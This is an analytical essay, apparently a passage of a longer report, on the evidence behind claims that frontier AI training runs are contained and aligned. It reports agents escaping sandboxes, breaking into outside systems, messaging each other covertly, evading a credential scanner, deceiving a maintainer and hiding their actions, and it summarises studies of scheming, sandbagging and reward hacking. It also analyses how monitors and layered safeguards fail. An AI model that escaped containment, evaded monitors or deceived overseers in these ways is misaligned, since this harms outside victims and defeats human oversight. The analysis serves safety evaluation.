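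A containment claim has to date the environment it describes, because engineers change a cluster's settings all the time. It also has to state the period it covers, since more time allows more attempts and more chances for someone to discover a flaw in the software. Finally, it has to name the boundary, because there are usually several, and a sandbox could easily contain a model at one but not at another. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models try to reach the live internet, escape internal security boundaries, and communicate with agents from which they should be isolated.

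Let 𝓑(c) be the set of all courses of action that a model of capability c could carry out, E the environment, T the period and p the highest probability that the claim allows. The claim is then

$$\max_{b\,\in\,\mathcal{B}(c)} P(\text{the model crosses the boundary during } T \mid b, E)\;\le\;p$$

An alignment claim is about how the model will probably behave, while a containment claim is about the worst behavior available to it. If no rollout in a pilot tries to leave the sandbox, the pilot provides some evidence of alignment but none of containment, because no rollout tested the sandbox.

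The formula also shows why a containment claim expires. A more capable model can take more courses of action, and the maximum over a larger set can't be smaller but may be much larger, even if the sandbox hasn't changed. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* quotes one form of that threshold as finding and exploiting unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its stricter controls. Some environments became unacceptable because of a finding about the model. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold, so a claim that Astra was contained could no longer rest on well-maintained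 software having no known flaws.

Developers need a scale of capability to say when a claim has expired, and there isn't yet a good one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, have proposed that developers prove their safeguards sufficient whenever a model is about to pass a set threshold. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other evaluations. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can hardly compare their perplexity values and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. This is a serious gap for containment, because a model could become much better at breaking into computers while its perplexity stayed the same. A more useful measure would be the share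 of a fixed set of break-in exercises that a model completes, at least until models complete them all.

### Design reviews and configuration audits

In a design review, security engineers study the environment's layout to work out what an attacker would have to defeat. The evidence is strongest when the layout has no route for an attacker to use, because the attacker's skill then matters much less. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes moving the training and evaluation of frontier models into offline environments for this kind of protection.

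A configuration audit checks whether the running system matches the engineers' design. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026) reports that OpenAI uses AI models to search its own systems for configuration errors, excessive permissions and unintended connections. A much simpler audit is to run a harmless program inside the sandbox that tries to contact the outside world every few minutes. Any successful attempt shows that the boundary is open. Failed attempts show that the program found no open connection, but they don't rule out that someone could break through the boundary.

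Audits that look for known flaws also depend on someone having recorded them. While testing its defences in the autumn, OpenAI found a vulnerability in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that a change to Brotli's source code had removed the root cause in February, but nobody knew then that it was a security problem, and no new version came out. An auditor who checked every program in the cluster against public lists of known flaws would probably have passed Brotli, because the public record of the flaw appeared only after OpenAI disclosed it.

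### Attacks by people

The more likely a human red team is to find a hole when one exists, the more informative its failed attack is. A developer can estimate that probability by planting flaws for the team to find, as in the earlier example of faulty training tasks. Another method comes from ecology, where researchers estimate the size of an animal population by marking and releasing some animals, then counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

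Suppose two teams attack the same sandbox without talking to each other. One finds 12 holes, the other finds 10, and 6 holes appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's holes, so its 10 holes are probably about half of the total, which would be about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain. The estimate will be too low if some holes are hard for everyone to find, because both teams will miss the same ones.

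Outside attackers often find things that insiders have missed. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review in 2026. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards but, according to the newspaper, they had not verified the fixes. The review is good evidence that the original system had vulnerabilities, but it provides little evidence about whether the repaired system is secure until someone attacks that system too.

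People also run out of time. A team of five works about 400 hours over two weeks. METR counted about 700 agents in the July attack on Hugging Face, and if each had worked for only a day, they would have worked 16,800 hours in total.

### Attacks by frontier checkpoints

Using models as red-teamers solves the shortage of human testing hours, and it clearly finds flaws. According to The Straits Times, teams of OpenAI's agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before it resumed training.

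A clean result is harder to interpret. The red-team model should attack at least as well as the model the sandbox has to contain. Before the run, however, the strongest available attacker is the first checkpoint, while the sandbox has to contain every checkpoint up to the last. The developer can narrow this gap by giving the red team advantages that the model in training won't have, such as the sandbox's source code, valid passwords or ten times the computing power. It can also repeat the attack with new checkpoints during the run. Each attack is then evidence only about training up to the next attack, and only if the model does not improve much in between.

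A model may also withhold effort. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists sandbagging, or intentional underperformance, as a research category, meaning an area that could pose risks of severe harm but does not yet meet the criteria for full tracking. Suppose a sandbox has a 50% chance of containing a hole, and a model trying its best would find the hole 90% of the time. If the model tries its best and reports nothing, the probability of a hole falls to about 9%. But if there is a 20% chance that the model is holding back and would report nothing whatever it found, a sandbox with a hole would get a clean report 28% of the time (20% plus a tenth of the remaining 80%). A clean report would then lower the probability of a hole only to about 22%. Even if the model always found the hole when it tried, the same 20% chance of holding back would leave the probability at about 17%.

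A red-team model may hold back without intending to deceive. For example, a model trained to avoid attacking computers may give up early when asked to attack one. Planting flaws for the model to find helps detect this, although it could report the obviously planted ones and withhold the others. Using red-team models from another developer would also help, if they were capable enough.

The larger difficulty is that a clean report from a model red team is convincing only if the red-team model tried to find holes and reported them honestly. The containment claim then depends on the alignment of a closely related model, when it should hold whatever the contained model tries to do. Engineers can check a reported hole themselves, so model red teams are much better at refuting containment claims than at supporting them.

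These tests are also dangerous to run, since the developer is instructing a capable model to escape. OpenAI's September guidelines require a safety analysis for using frontier checkpoints this way. American federal agencies later set a stricter condition, that operators should use AI systems for red-teaming only where "out-of-scope actions could not result in harm to critical systems" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*). So a sandbox test needs its own containment claim. A developer can avoid an endless regress by running the test inside an outer boundary that it has already tested in other ways, and by starting with weaker checkpoints, but it can't get its first evidence about containment from its strongest model.

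### Operating history and sample audits

A record of earlier runs has the advantage that nobody designed it as a test. Few such records are public, and the figures that circulate are hard to use. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, summarising a sponsored article, reports six incidents in 141,006 evaluations at one unnamed laboratory. If the count is right, that is about one incident in 23,500 evaluations. The same rate per rollout would produce about 85 incidents in a run of two million rollouts, so a record that sounds reassuring may not be.

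Any such count includes only the incidents that somebody noticed, and noticing can take months. TechRadar's opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists several delays. A false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its model Gemini. The author has a commercial interest in alarming readers, but such delays do weaken the evidence from a clean record. If incidents often take ten weeks to surface, the most recent ten weeks, which cover the newest models, should count for very little.

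Sample audits are used to find what the monitors missed. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, OpenAI screens activity with activation probes, small detectors that read patterns in a model's internal activity, and further reviews a random 5% of what the probes pass. In the invented run, the monitor overlooked about 18 attempts to leave the sandbox. A 5% sample would include none of those 18 about 40% of the time (0.95 to the 18th power). If reviewers found nothing in the 100,000 sampled rollouts, then by the rule of three, the whole run could still contain about 60 missed attempts.

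A sample of this size can therefore show that a monitor isn't missing thousands of cases, but it has only a 1 in 20 chance of including one particular escape. NDTV Profit reports that frontier RL runs skip the probes and go straight to a reviewer model. For those runs, a useful sample would have to come from what the reviewer model passes, and the auditors would need another way to judge it, because a second copy of the same reviewer would probably overlook the same things.

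### The Hugging Face incident

Before July, OpenAI ran its cybersecurity evaluations in separate software containers. Agents could install software through an internal package service without contacting the public internet directly. OpenAI assumed that agents could use this service only to get packages and could not communicate with one another. The evidence for these assumptions was mainly the system's design. According to the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), that design balanced security against usefulness based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time.

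The first evidence against the assumption appeared two months before the incident. On 8 May an agent in a training run, stuck on a task that was impossible offline, tried and failed to get out through the package service. Later that month agents began using the service to leave one another messages, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around the same time. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were misusing the service, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. After the service broke down on 4 July, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it.

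OpenAI took that installation offline, blocked the weaknesses it knew about and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents began to escape through a previously unknown flaw in the same service. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

The failed assumption was that the package service was part of the containment boundary. This was true only for a model that could not find new flaws in the service. The early July repair relied on a similar assumption, that fixing the known flaws would secure the boundary, which held for about a day.

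The attackers also acted together. ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* cites METR's count of 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that exchanged more than 70,000 notes and messages. A red-team test with one agent would have supported containment claims only about an agent acting alone. According to OpenAI's technical report, the July agents that devised a new way of passing messages ran on a model OpenAI had trained while the earlier message board was in use. The report does not establish that the model learned to pass messages during that training, but if it did, a containment failure in training made the model harder to contain.

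### The network escape of 20 September

By September, OpenAI had isolated its workloads more strongly, attacked its own research environments and expanded its monitoring. According to its August account, OpenAI designed the new network controls so that a single compromise of a workload or supporting service would not, by itself, open a way to the internet. The assumption on 20 September that the agent in training could not reach the internet rested on this design and several weeks of testing, which was considerably more evidence than there had been in July.

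The agent got out through a configuration error in the filtering of address lookups, so the premise that the running system matched the design was false. The August goal covered an attacker who breaks one component but not an engineer who leaves a gap, although a reader of the safety documentation could easily have thought it covered both. The automatic stop failed, but staff were looking at the alert within 18 minutes. In July, by contrast, the attack on Hugging Face had been over for nearly a week before OpenAI noticed anything suspicious.

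### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

In late July Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from an evaluation environment and broken into the systems of outside organisations. Infosecurity Magazine reports that three models were involved, including Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. The test machines were assumed to be offline, and the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The machines were in fact connected to the internet, because of what TechRadar describes as a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner. The evidence for isolation seems to have been each organisation's understanding of what the other had set up.

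The claimed boundary did not exist, so no model had to defeat a sandbox to get online. The small program that tries to contact the outside world would very probably have exposed this on the first day. It might also have caught the September error if it had tested address lookups as well as ordinary connections. Of the three cases, only the Hugging Face incident clearly needed a model that could find unknown flaws. A developer that worries only about superhuman attackers may neglect the simple checks that could have prevented the other two.

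### When two safeguards fail together

Developers answer the weakness of any single safeguard by adding more of them. If a sandbox misses 1% of escape attempts and an outer network barrier also misses 1%, then both miss 0.01%, provided their failures are independent. Reliability engineers have a simple way of relaxing this assumption, the beta-factor model. Let q be the share of attempts that each layer misses, and β the share of those failures that come from a cause common to both layers. Then

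$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta q + \big((1-\beta)\,q\big)^2$$

With q = 1% and β = 10%, the first term is 0.1% and the second is 0.0081%, for a total of about 0.11%, eleven times the figure for independent layers. In the invented run with 600 escape attempts, the chance that at least one gets past both layers rises from about 6% to about 48%.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both of two layers miss | All of three layers miss |
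|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

The last column assumes that the common cause defeats all three layers. Adding the third layer makes joint failure a hundred times rarer if the layers are independent, but has almost no effect if the common-cause share is 10%. In that case, the developer would do better to find and remove the common cause.

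Layers can also fail together without sharing any component. Suppose 99 of every 100 attempts never succeed, while one is expert and gets past each of two layers 90% of the time. Tested separately, each layer misses 0.9% of attempts, and multiplying those rates suggests that both will miss fewer than 0.01%. The real rate is 0.81%, because only expert attempts get past the first layer, and 90% of those also get past the second. This dependence is likely to get worse with training, as expert attempts become more common.

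The incidents are evidence that safeguards can depend on one another. In July, several safeguards relied on one package service. Many workloads used it with shared credentials, agents in separate containers communicated through it, and it became the way out to the internet. In its incident report, OpenAI concluded that security controls must be "independent of one another" across prevention, detection and mitigation. The vulnerability that METR and Redwood found would have made monitoring depend on containment, since an agent that escaped could also have hidden its actions from the monitor. In Anthropic's evaluations, a single mistake affected both containment and alignment. Because the machines were wrongly believed to be offline, the boundary was left open and the models were told that nothing outside was real, which gave them less reason for restraint.

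Evidence of independence is scarcer. In August OpenAI reported that it had reconfigured its environment to remove potentially vulnerable shared services. This removes some common causes of failure, but only those that somebody has recognised. The October red-teaming provides more direct evidence. Some of the tests described in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* assumed that the inner protections had already failed and examined whether an agent could still reach the internet.

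Tests of this kind measure how often the outer layer fails when the inner one already has, which is the rate needed for the multiplication. They also require fewer attempts. By the rule of three, demonstrating a joint failure rate of 0.01% directly would take 30,000 attempts without an escape. A developer could get roughly the same result from 300 attempts against the inner layer and another 300 against the outer layer with the inner one already broken, if none of them succeeded. The second set has to start from the position a real escape would leave, including whatever passwords, tools and helpers the agent had collected, because starting without them would again measure the outer layer on its own.

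### What the federal agencies ask operators to test

On 16 October 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The practices refer throughout to "super intelligence" (SI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order had told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The practices are therefore not limited to superhuman systems.

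National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines an SI control incident as one or more agents taking significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to define the task or ensure human oversight. It defines a near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one. By these definitions, the failed attempt of 8 May was arguably a near miss, and the internet access of 26 May, six weeks before anyone at Hugging Face was affected, was probably an incident.

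"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. If a hostile web page hijacks an agent, which then leaves its sandbox, the agencies do not count this as a control incident. Anthropic's case is harder to classify, because models that believed they were in a simulation may have thought the break-ins were their assigned task. The distinction is useful for investigating motives, but a containment claim is about what the model can reach, regardless of who or what prompted it. A developer that counts only control incidents could report none even though an agent had left its sandbox.

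The practices fill part of a gap in OpenAI's September guidelines, which mostly required evidence about alignment. Operators should define each agent's security boundary and permitted scope of action, which is a large part of stating a containment claim. They should design controls expecting agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Before deploying the controls, they should have both people and AI systems attack them, and then do the same to the monitors. National Law Review adds that operators should treat the outputs a monitor reads as possible attacks on the monitor. The agencies also recommend canaries, which are decoys placed where no agent should be able to reach them. If an agent touches one, that is unusually clear evidence that containment failed, because a contained agent could not have reached it.

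After an incident, operators should rebuild from verified copies of the model and its software, and repair or report the flaws that the agent exploited. Before restarting, they should check that the monitors, logs, lists of permitted network destinations, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits work. Of these checks, the shutdown test would have helped OpenAI most in September. If the incident happened during training, operators should also avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect.

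The agencies want operators to verify that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for instance by replaying it. OpenAI has done this with the Hugging Face attack. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the recorded escape, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI built those monitors after studying the same attack, which gave them an advantage they won't have against a new one. A replay also repeats a fixed sequence of actions, so it can't show what the agents would have tried next if the new controls had blocked them.

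## Evidence that a model is aligned

A replay can show whether new monitors would have caught the July attack. It can't show why the agents attacked, or whether the next checkpoint would do the same if nothing stopped it. Those are questions about alignment, and a developer who calls a model aligned could mean any of four things:

1. A clean record: nobody observed a misaligned act.
2. A low tested rate: such acts are rare in the conditions the developer tested.
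3. A low rate in use: they are rare in the conditions where the model will actually work.
4. Sound aims: the model would behave well even if misbehaving paid off and nobody would notice.

Suppose the logs from the pilot for the invented three-week run had shown no attempts to leave the sandbox. This would support a low rate of attempts in testing only if the pilot covered enough different environments and the monitor would have caught an attempt. To conclude that the rate would also be low in the run itself, we would also need the pilot to resemble the run. Showing that the model has sound aims would take a different kind of evidence, because a model that behaves well for a bad reason leaves the same logs as one that behaves well for a good reason.

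For a training run, "use" means the training itself. The developer's job is easier in one respect than it is for customer use, because the developer can draw test tasks, including broken ones, from the dataset that the run will use, but can't draw them from requests that millions of customers have yet to make.

Even a model with good aims can delete the wrong directory by mistake, and one with bad aims can go three weeks without doing anything wrong. The safety case for the invented three-week run needs only a low rate of unauthorised acts during the run. The model's aims become important when it is used outside the run, for instance to write training data for its successors, because nobody can test it in every situation it will then meet.

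| Evidence | Bears most directly on | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests | Low tested rate | The model recognises the test |
| Records of limited use | Clean record, low rate in use | Monitors miss acts, or conditions change as access widens |
| Review of training data and graders | Sound aims, by way of their causes | Reviewers overlook exploitable tasks |
| Reasoning traces | Sound aims | The model doesn't write down what drives it |
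| Interpretability | Sound aims | Researchers find a signal that the model doesn't act on |
| Deliberately misaligned models | How well the other methods work | Real misalignment differs from the trained kind |

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, will assess a narrower alignment claim at OpenAI under an agreement of November 2026. The claim concerns subversion, meaning models that "covertly work against their developers' intentions" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). According to thezvi, Apollo will examine four claims: that training did not incentivise subversion, that strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

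These claims do different jobs in the argument. In terms of Bayes' rule, the claim about training affects the prior, because a reviewer has less reason to expect a subversive model if subversive rollouts never earned high scores. The claims about elicitation and internal use are observations, and the claim about reasoning helps determine how much those observations are worth. Let e be the probability that a subversive model would attempt something during the search, and d the probability that the searchers would notice. Then

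$$P(\text{nothing found}\mid\text{subversive}) = 1 - e\,d$$

If a search has a 90% chance of getting a subversive model to misbehave (e = 0.9) and a 90% chance of detecting that misbehaviour (d = 0.9), the model gets through 19% of the time. A clean search then lowers a 20% probability of subversion to about 4.5%, assuming the search never flags an innocent model. If the model's reasoning is so hard to read that d drops to 0.3, a clean search lowers the probability only to about 15%. If d stays at 0.9 but the model recognises most of the tests, so that e drops to 0.2, the probability falls only to 17%. Better monitoring can't fix that last case, because the model rarely misbehaves during the tests.

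The claim about training is probably the easiest to check, because the developer has the records. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from the user. Anyone with access to the rollouts could check whether those with such notes scored above average. If they did, the training update made the notes more likely, even if no one intended it. If not, the developer has to look for another cause.

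Even if all four claims held, they would show only that the model isn't subversive, which is a narrower conclusion than alignment. A model could openly exceed its instructions, or break into a stranger's server because it infers that the task requires it, without being subversive in this sense. The agreement also limits Apollo's access to particular models and periods, so its findings won't necessarily apply to the next training run.

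### Tests that the model recognises

OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes a test, run with Apollo, of a way to train models not to scheme. Scheming means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. The researchers taught o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of rules against deception before acting. They then counted covert actions, defined as deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to the task, in more than 180 environments that other researchers had built separately from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

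That is strong evidence that the rate is low in tests. But it might be low because the models learned to scheme less, or because they got better at noticing tests. To find out whether noticing mattered, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. Covert actions increased when they removed thoughts about being tested and decreased when they inserted such thoughts. Awareness of testing grew during the training against scheming and during ordinary RL aimed only at capability. In one experimental run, it rose from 2% to 20.6%.

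A short calculation shows what such a rise can do to a test score. If a model recognises a share a of its tests and never misbehaves in those, while it misbehaves at rate r in the rest, then

$$\text{observed rate} = (1-a)\,r$$

If r stays at 10%, a rise in awareness from 2% to 20.6% lowers the observed rate of misbehaviour from 9.8% to 7.9%. A developer would report that misbehaviour had dropped by a fifth, although the model misbehaved just as often as before in situations it did not identify as tests.

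The same formula suggests that awareness of testing is unlikely to explain the whole thirtyfold reduction. o3 would have had to recognise about 97% of the tests for its rate to drop from 13% to 0.4% with no change in its underlying behaviour. The training probably made the models less deceptive, though perhaps by much less than thirtyfold. On conversations that resembled real ChatGPT use, deception fell by a little more than half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI measured this differently and warns against comparing the two reductions directly, but lists awareness of testing as one possible reason for the gap.

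Researchers usually count a model as aware of being tested when it says so, but a model can notice a test without mentioning it. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which models without written reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, yet did not obviously behave as though unaware. *EvalDetectBench* also asked 12 models directly whether a transcript came from a test, and they scored above 0.75 on a measure called AUROC. This means that, given one transcript from a test and one from real use, they would rate the test as more test-like more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An earlier benchmark, with 1,000 transcripts, found scores of up to 0.95 in tasks where the model acts as an agent.

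A model that recognises a test when asked may not wonder about it unprompted, so the true rate of evaluation awareness could lie almost anywhere between the rates those two measures give. This is a problem for the "blocking thresholds" in OpenAI's September guidelines, because a threshold on spoken awareness is easiest to meet with a model that has stopped mentioning it. The problem isn't fading. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that Meta's Muse Spark, assessed in May 2026, had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had seen until then.

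Other tests probably err in the opposite direction because researchers design them to provoke misbehaviour. When OpenAI and another developer tested each other's models, OpenAI said it aimed to explore propensities, not to estimate real-world likelihoods. Anthropic (2026) similarly says its simulations with 14 models from six developers describe what turns up when researchers actively look for misbehaviour. Provocation raises the observed rate of misbehaviour and awareness of being tested lowers it, but the size of either effect is hard to know without data from real use. For some everyday behaviour, the tests seem too favourable. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* says that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often behave worse in practice than Anthropic's published assessments suggest. This is one researcher's impression, but it concerns real use, where most of the evidence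 is missing.

### 122 runs with open internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, unintentionally collected some evidence about how models treat real targets. In July 2026 it was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent has to solve a security challenge. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with open internet access so that they could download tools, and with the developers' filters against cyber misuse switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

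Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%, with a 95% interval from about 4.5% to 14.4%. That average doesn't describe any of the models well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten, in 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, in 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models had none in 44 runs combined.

The interval also assumes the runs were independent, and they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 unsanctioned actions to one sustained line of activity by a single agent. If some of the later runs went wrong because of what an earlier one left behind, the ten runs contain only a few independent cases, and the real uncertainty is wider than the interval.

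Both models behaved this way in these runs without anyone asking them to. The runs are much weaker evidence of how often it would happen among customers, who get the models with the filters on. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed, although agents misbehaved in other runs where they had everything they needed. AISI does not claim to know how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

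A frontier RL run resembles this test more than ordinary use does. Models in training make thousands of attempts at hard and sometimes impossible tasks, like the impossible task that preceded the first escape attempt at OpenAI in May. AISI's result therefore deserves more weight in a review of a training run than in a review of a chatbot. This holds even if the run has no internet access, because an agent that invents false identities to finish a task may well look for other ways around the rules of its sandbox.

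The agent's invented identities may also be evidence about its aims, but AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that its targets were real. If it believed it was in a fictional exercise, it might have seen the deception as part of the exercise. After its models' security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for these behaviours, including a misconfigured security challenge with no permitted solution.

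### Turning failures into tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that can work on one problem for very long periods. The company's existing tests had missed several kinds of failure that appeared during limited internal use, and it spent part of that summer turning failures into tests. In one case, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, while the project's public instructions asked for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential, so it split the credential into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when the program ran.

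Earlier models had given up on the GitHub submission. They stayed inside the sandbox because they lacked persistence and skill, so this was poor evidence that their aims were good. A developer reading only the logs could easily have wrongly concluded that they were respecting the rules.

The credential case would be hard to classify under Apollo's claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The model was clearly getting round a safeguard, but it said so in its comments to the user and in its reasoning, so it was hardly covert. Whether this counts as attempted subversion depends on how assessors define the term, which they would need to settle before they start counting cases.

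OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and retrained the model. It had found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long rollouts, and training for better memory kept the model aligned for longer. This is mildly reassuring about the model's aims, since better memory wouldn't make a model follow rules it meant to break. OpenAI's post also reports, without giving figures, that improving on the incident-based tests led to safer behaviour in production. Most behavioural tests lack this link between the rate measured in tests and the rate in use.

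Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the original situations with new safeguards, including a monitor that follows whole sessions and can pause them. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that timed out but would otherwise have killed every process the model was allowed to kill. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the model did not necessarily attempt the same misaligned action in the replay. This makes the comparison noisier, but it also tests the safeguards more broadly than replaying recorded actions would.

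A replay gives less support to claims about new failures when more kinds of failure remain unseen. In 1953, I. J. Good published a way to estimate the probability that the next case will be of a new kind, and credited the idea to Alan Turing. The probability is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of cases. If a developer has recorded 40 incidents of 12 kinds, and 6 of those kinds occurred only once, the next incident has about a 15% chance of being a new kind. A monitor that catches 95% of the known kinds but only half of the new ones would then catch about 88% overall, while a replay of the recorded incidents would show 95%.

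The developer can estimate how well the monitor handles new kinds of incident by building it from some known kinds and testing it on the rest. Good's estimate is optimistic for a model in training because it assumes that future incidents come from the same mixture as past ones. A model that is becoming more capable and persistent will probably produce new kinds faster.

On 20 July OpenAI reported that it had observed no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it restored access. But it had noticed the first signs of the Hugging Face attack only the day before, and when detection is that slow, a few weeks with no serious circumvention observed are weak evidence.

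### Training data and graders

A developer can also look for the causes of misalignment before any misaligned act occurs, by reviewing the training tasks and graders. A 2025 Anthropic study is a large part of the case for doing so. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive and sabotage, which nobody had trained it to do. Strict instructions not to cheat made this worse, plausibly because a model rewarded for cheating against orders learns to disobey as well as to cheat.

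*Training a misaligned reward seeker* (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar experiment at a larger scale. The researchers trained a model the size of Anthropic's Opus on 80 production environments that they knew a model could exploit. In simulations of recent incidents, the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, escaped its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In one simulation, based on AISI's case, the researchers told the model that it had access to the real internet and that everything outside the evaluation was off limits. It attacked outside infrastructure even after describing that infrastructure as real, which makes it less likely that this model acted as it did because it thought nothing was real.

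The starting checkpoint never made an unauthorised attack, which suggests that reward hacking was the cause. But Hacker-Opus had also received much more RL training, which could account for some of the difference. A better comparison would be a second model trained for just as long on repaired versions of the same environments. Qi and colleagues call their conclusion tentative, and suggest only that reward hacking is a plausible risk factor behind the recent incidents.

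Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader and offered no reward for misbehaving, which is the most important finding for a safety case. A developer who relied on such tests would have accurately reported a low rate of misbehavior in them, but the rate in a training run, where nearly everything has a grader, could have been very high. However, the model's bad aims seem to have been quite narrow. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotaged research or sought rewards beyond its immediate task.

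The number of exploitable tasks left after a data review is therefore evidence about a model's aims as well as its cheating. Nobody can yet convert that number into a probability of misalignment. Hacker-Opus trained on environments that its developers had chosen for their flaws, and a normal run should contain far fewer flawed environments. Training runs in which 1%, 5% and 20% of tasks are exploitable would help show how much cheating it takes to produce misalignment.

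The training rollouts are also worth searching for misbehaviour. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) points out that tests on a checkpoint show only how the model behaves in those tests, whereas training data can show whether it misbehaved, and was rewarded for it, in the tasks that shaped it. Some developers already run such searches. *Reward Hacking*, by hugobowne, summarises an assessment in which Anthropic reviewed several hundred thousand training transcripts. The model had tried to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and succeeded in about 0.01%. In the invented run of two million rollouts, those rates would mean 1,000 attempts and 200 successes. Because the "use" here is the training itself, this is direct evidence of the rate in use. It comes too late to justify the run that produced it, but it's probably the best evidence available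 for a similar later run.

### Reasoning traces and model internals

Reasoning traces have provided much of the best evidence so far about models' aims. The researchers in the 2025 scheming study could edit a model's thoughts about testing only because the model wrote them down, and Hacker-Opus openly reasoned about satisfying the grader. An aligned model is very unlikely to write a plan for sabotage, so a trace that contains one is very strong evidence of misalignment. Finding no such plan is reassuring only if a misaligned model would have written its plan down.

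Apollo Research argues that a scheming model escapes detection only if it chooses well when to act and people can't understand its reasoning. As models become better strategists, developers will increasingly have to depend on that reasoning staying readable, and GPT-6 Astra already shows reduced monitorability. Apollo therefore wants assessors to examine checkpoints from the middle of a training run, because a model might state a misaligned goal plainly at that stage but no longer state it by the end.

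Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, could in principle reveal what the traces leave out. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six openly available models to tell test prompts from real ones, and the AUROC was above 0.7 in every model. So the models represent the difference internally, but an AUROC of 0.7 is much too low to judge whether a model recognised any single test. To show that a model also uses this signal, researchers have to alter it and see whether the behaviour changes, as they did with the written reasoning.

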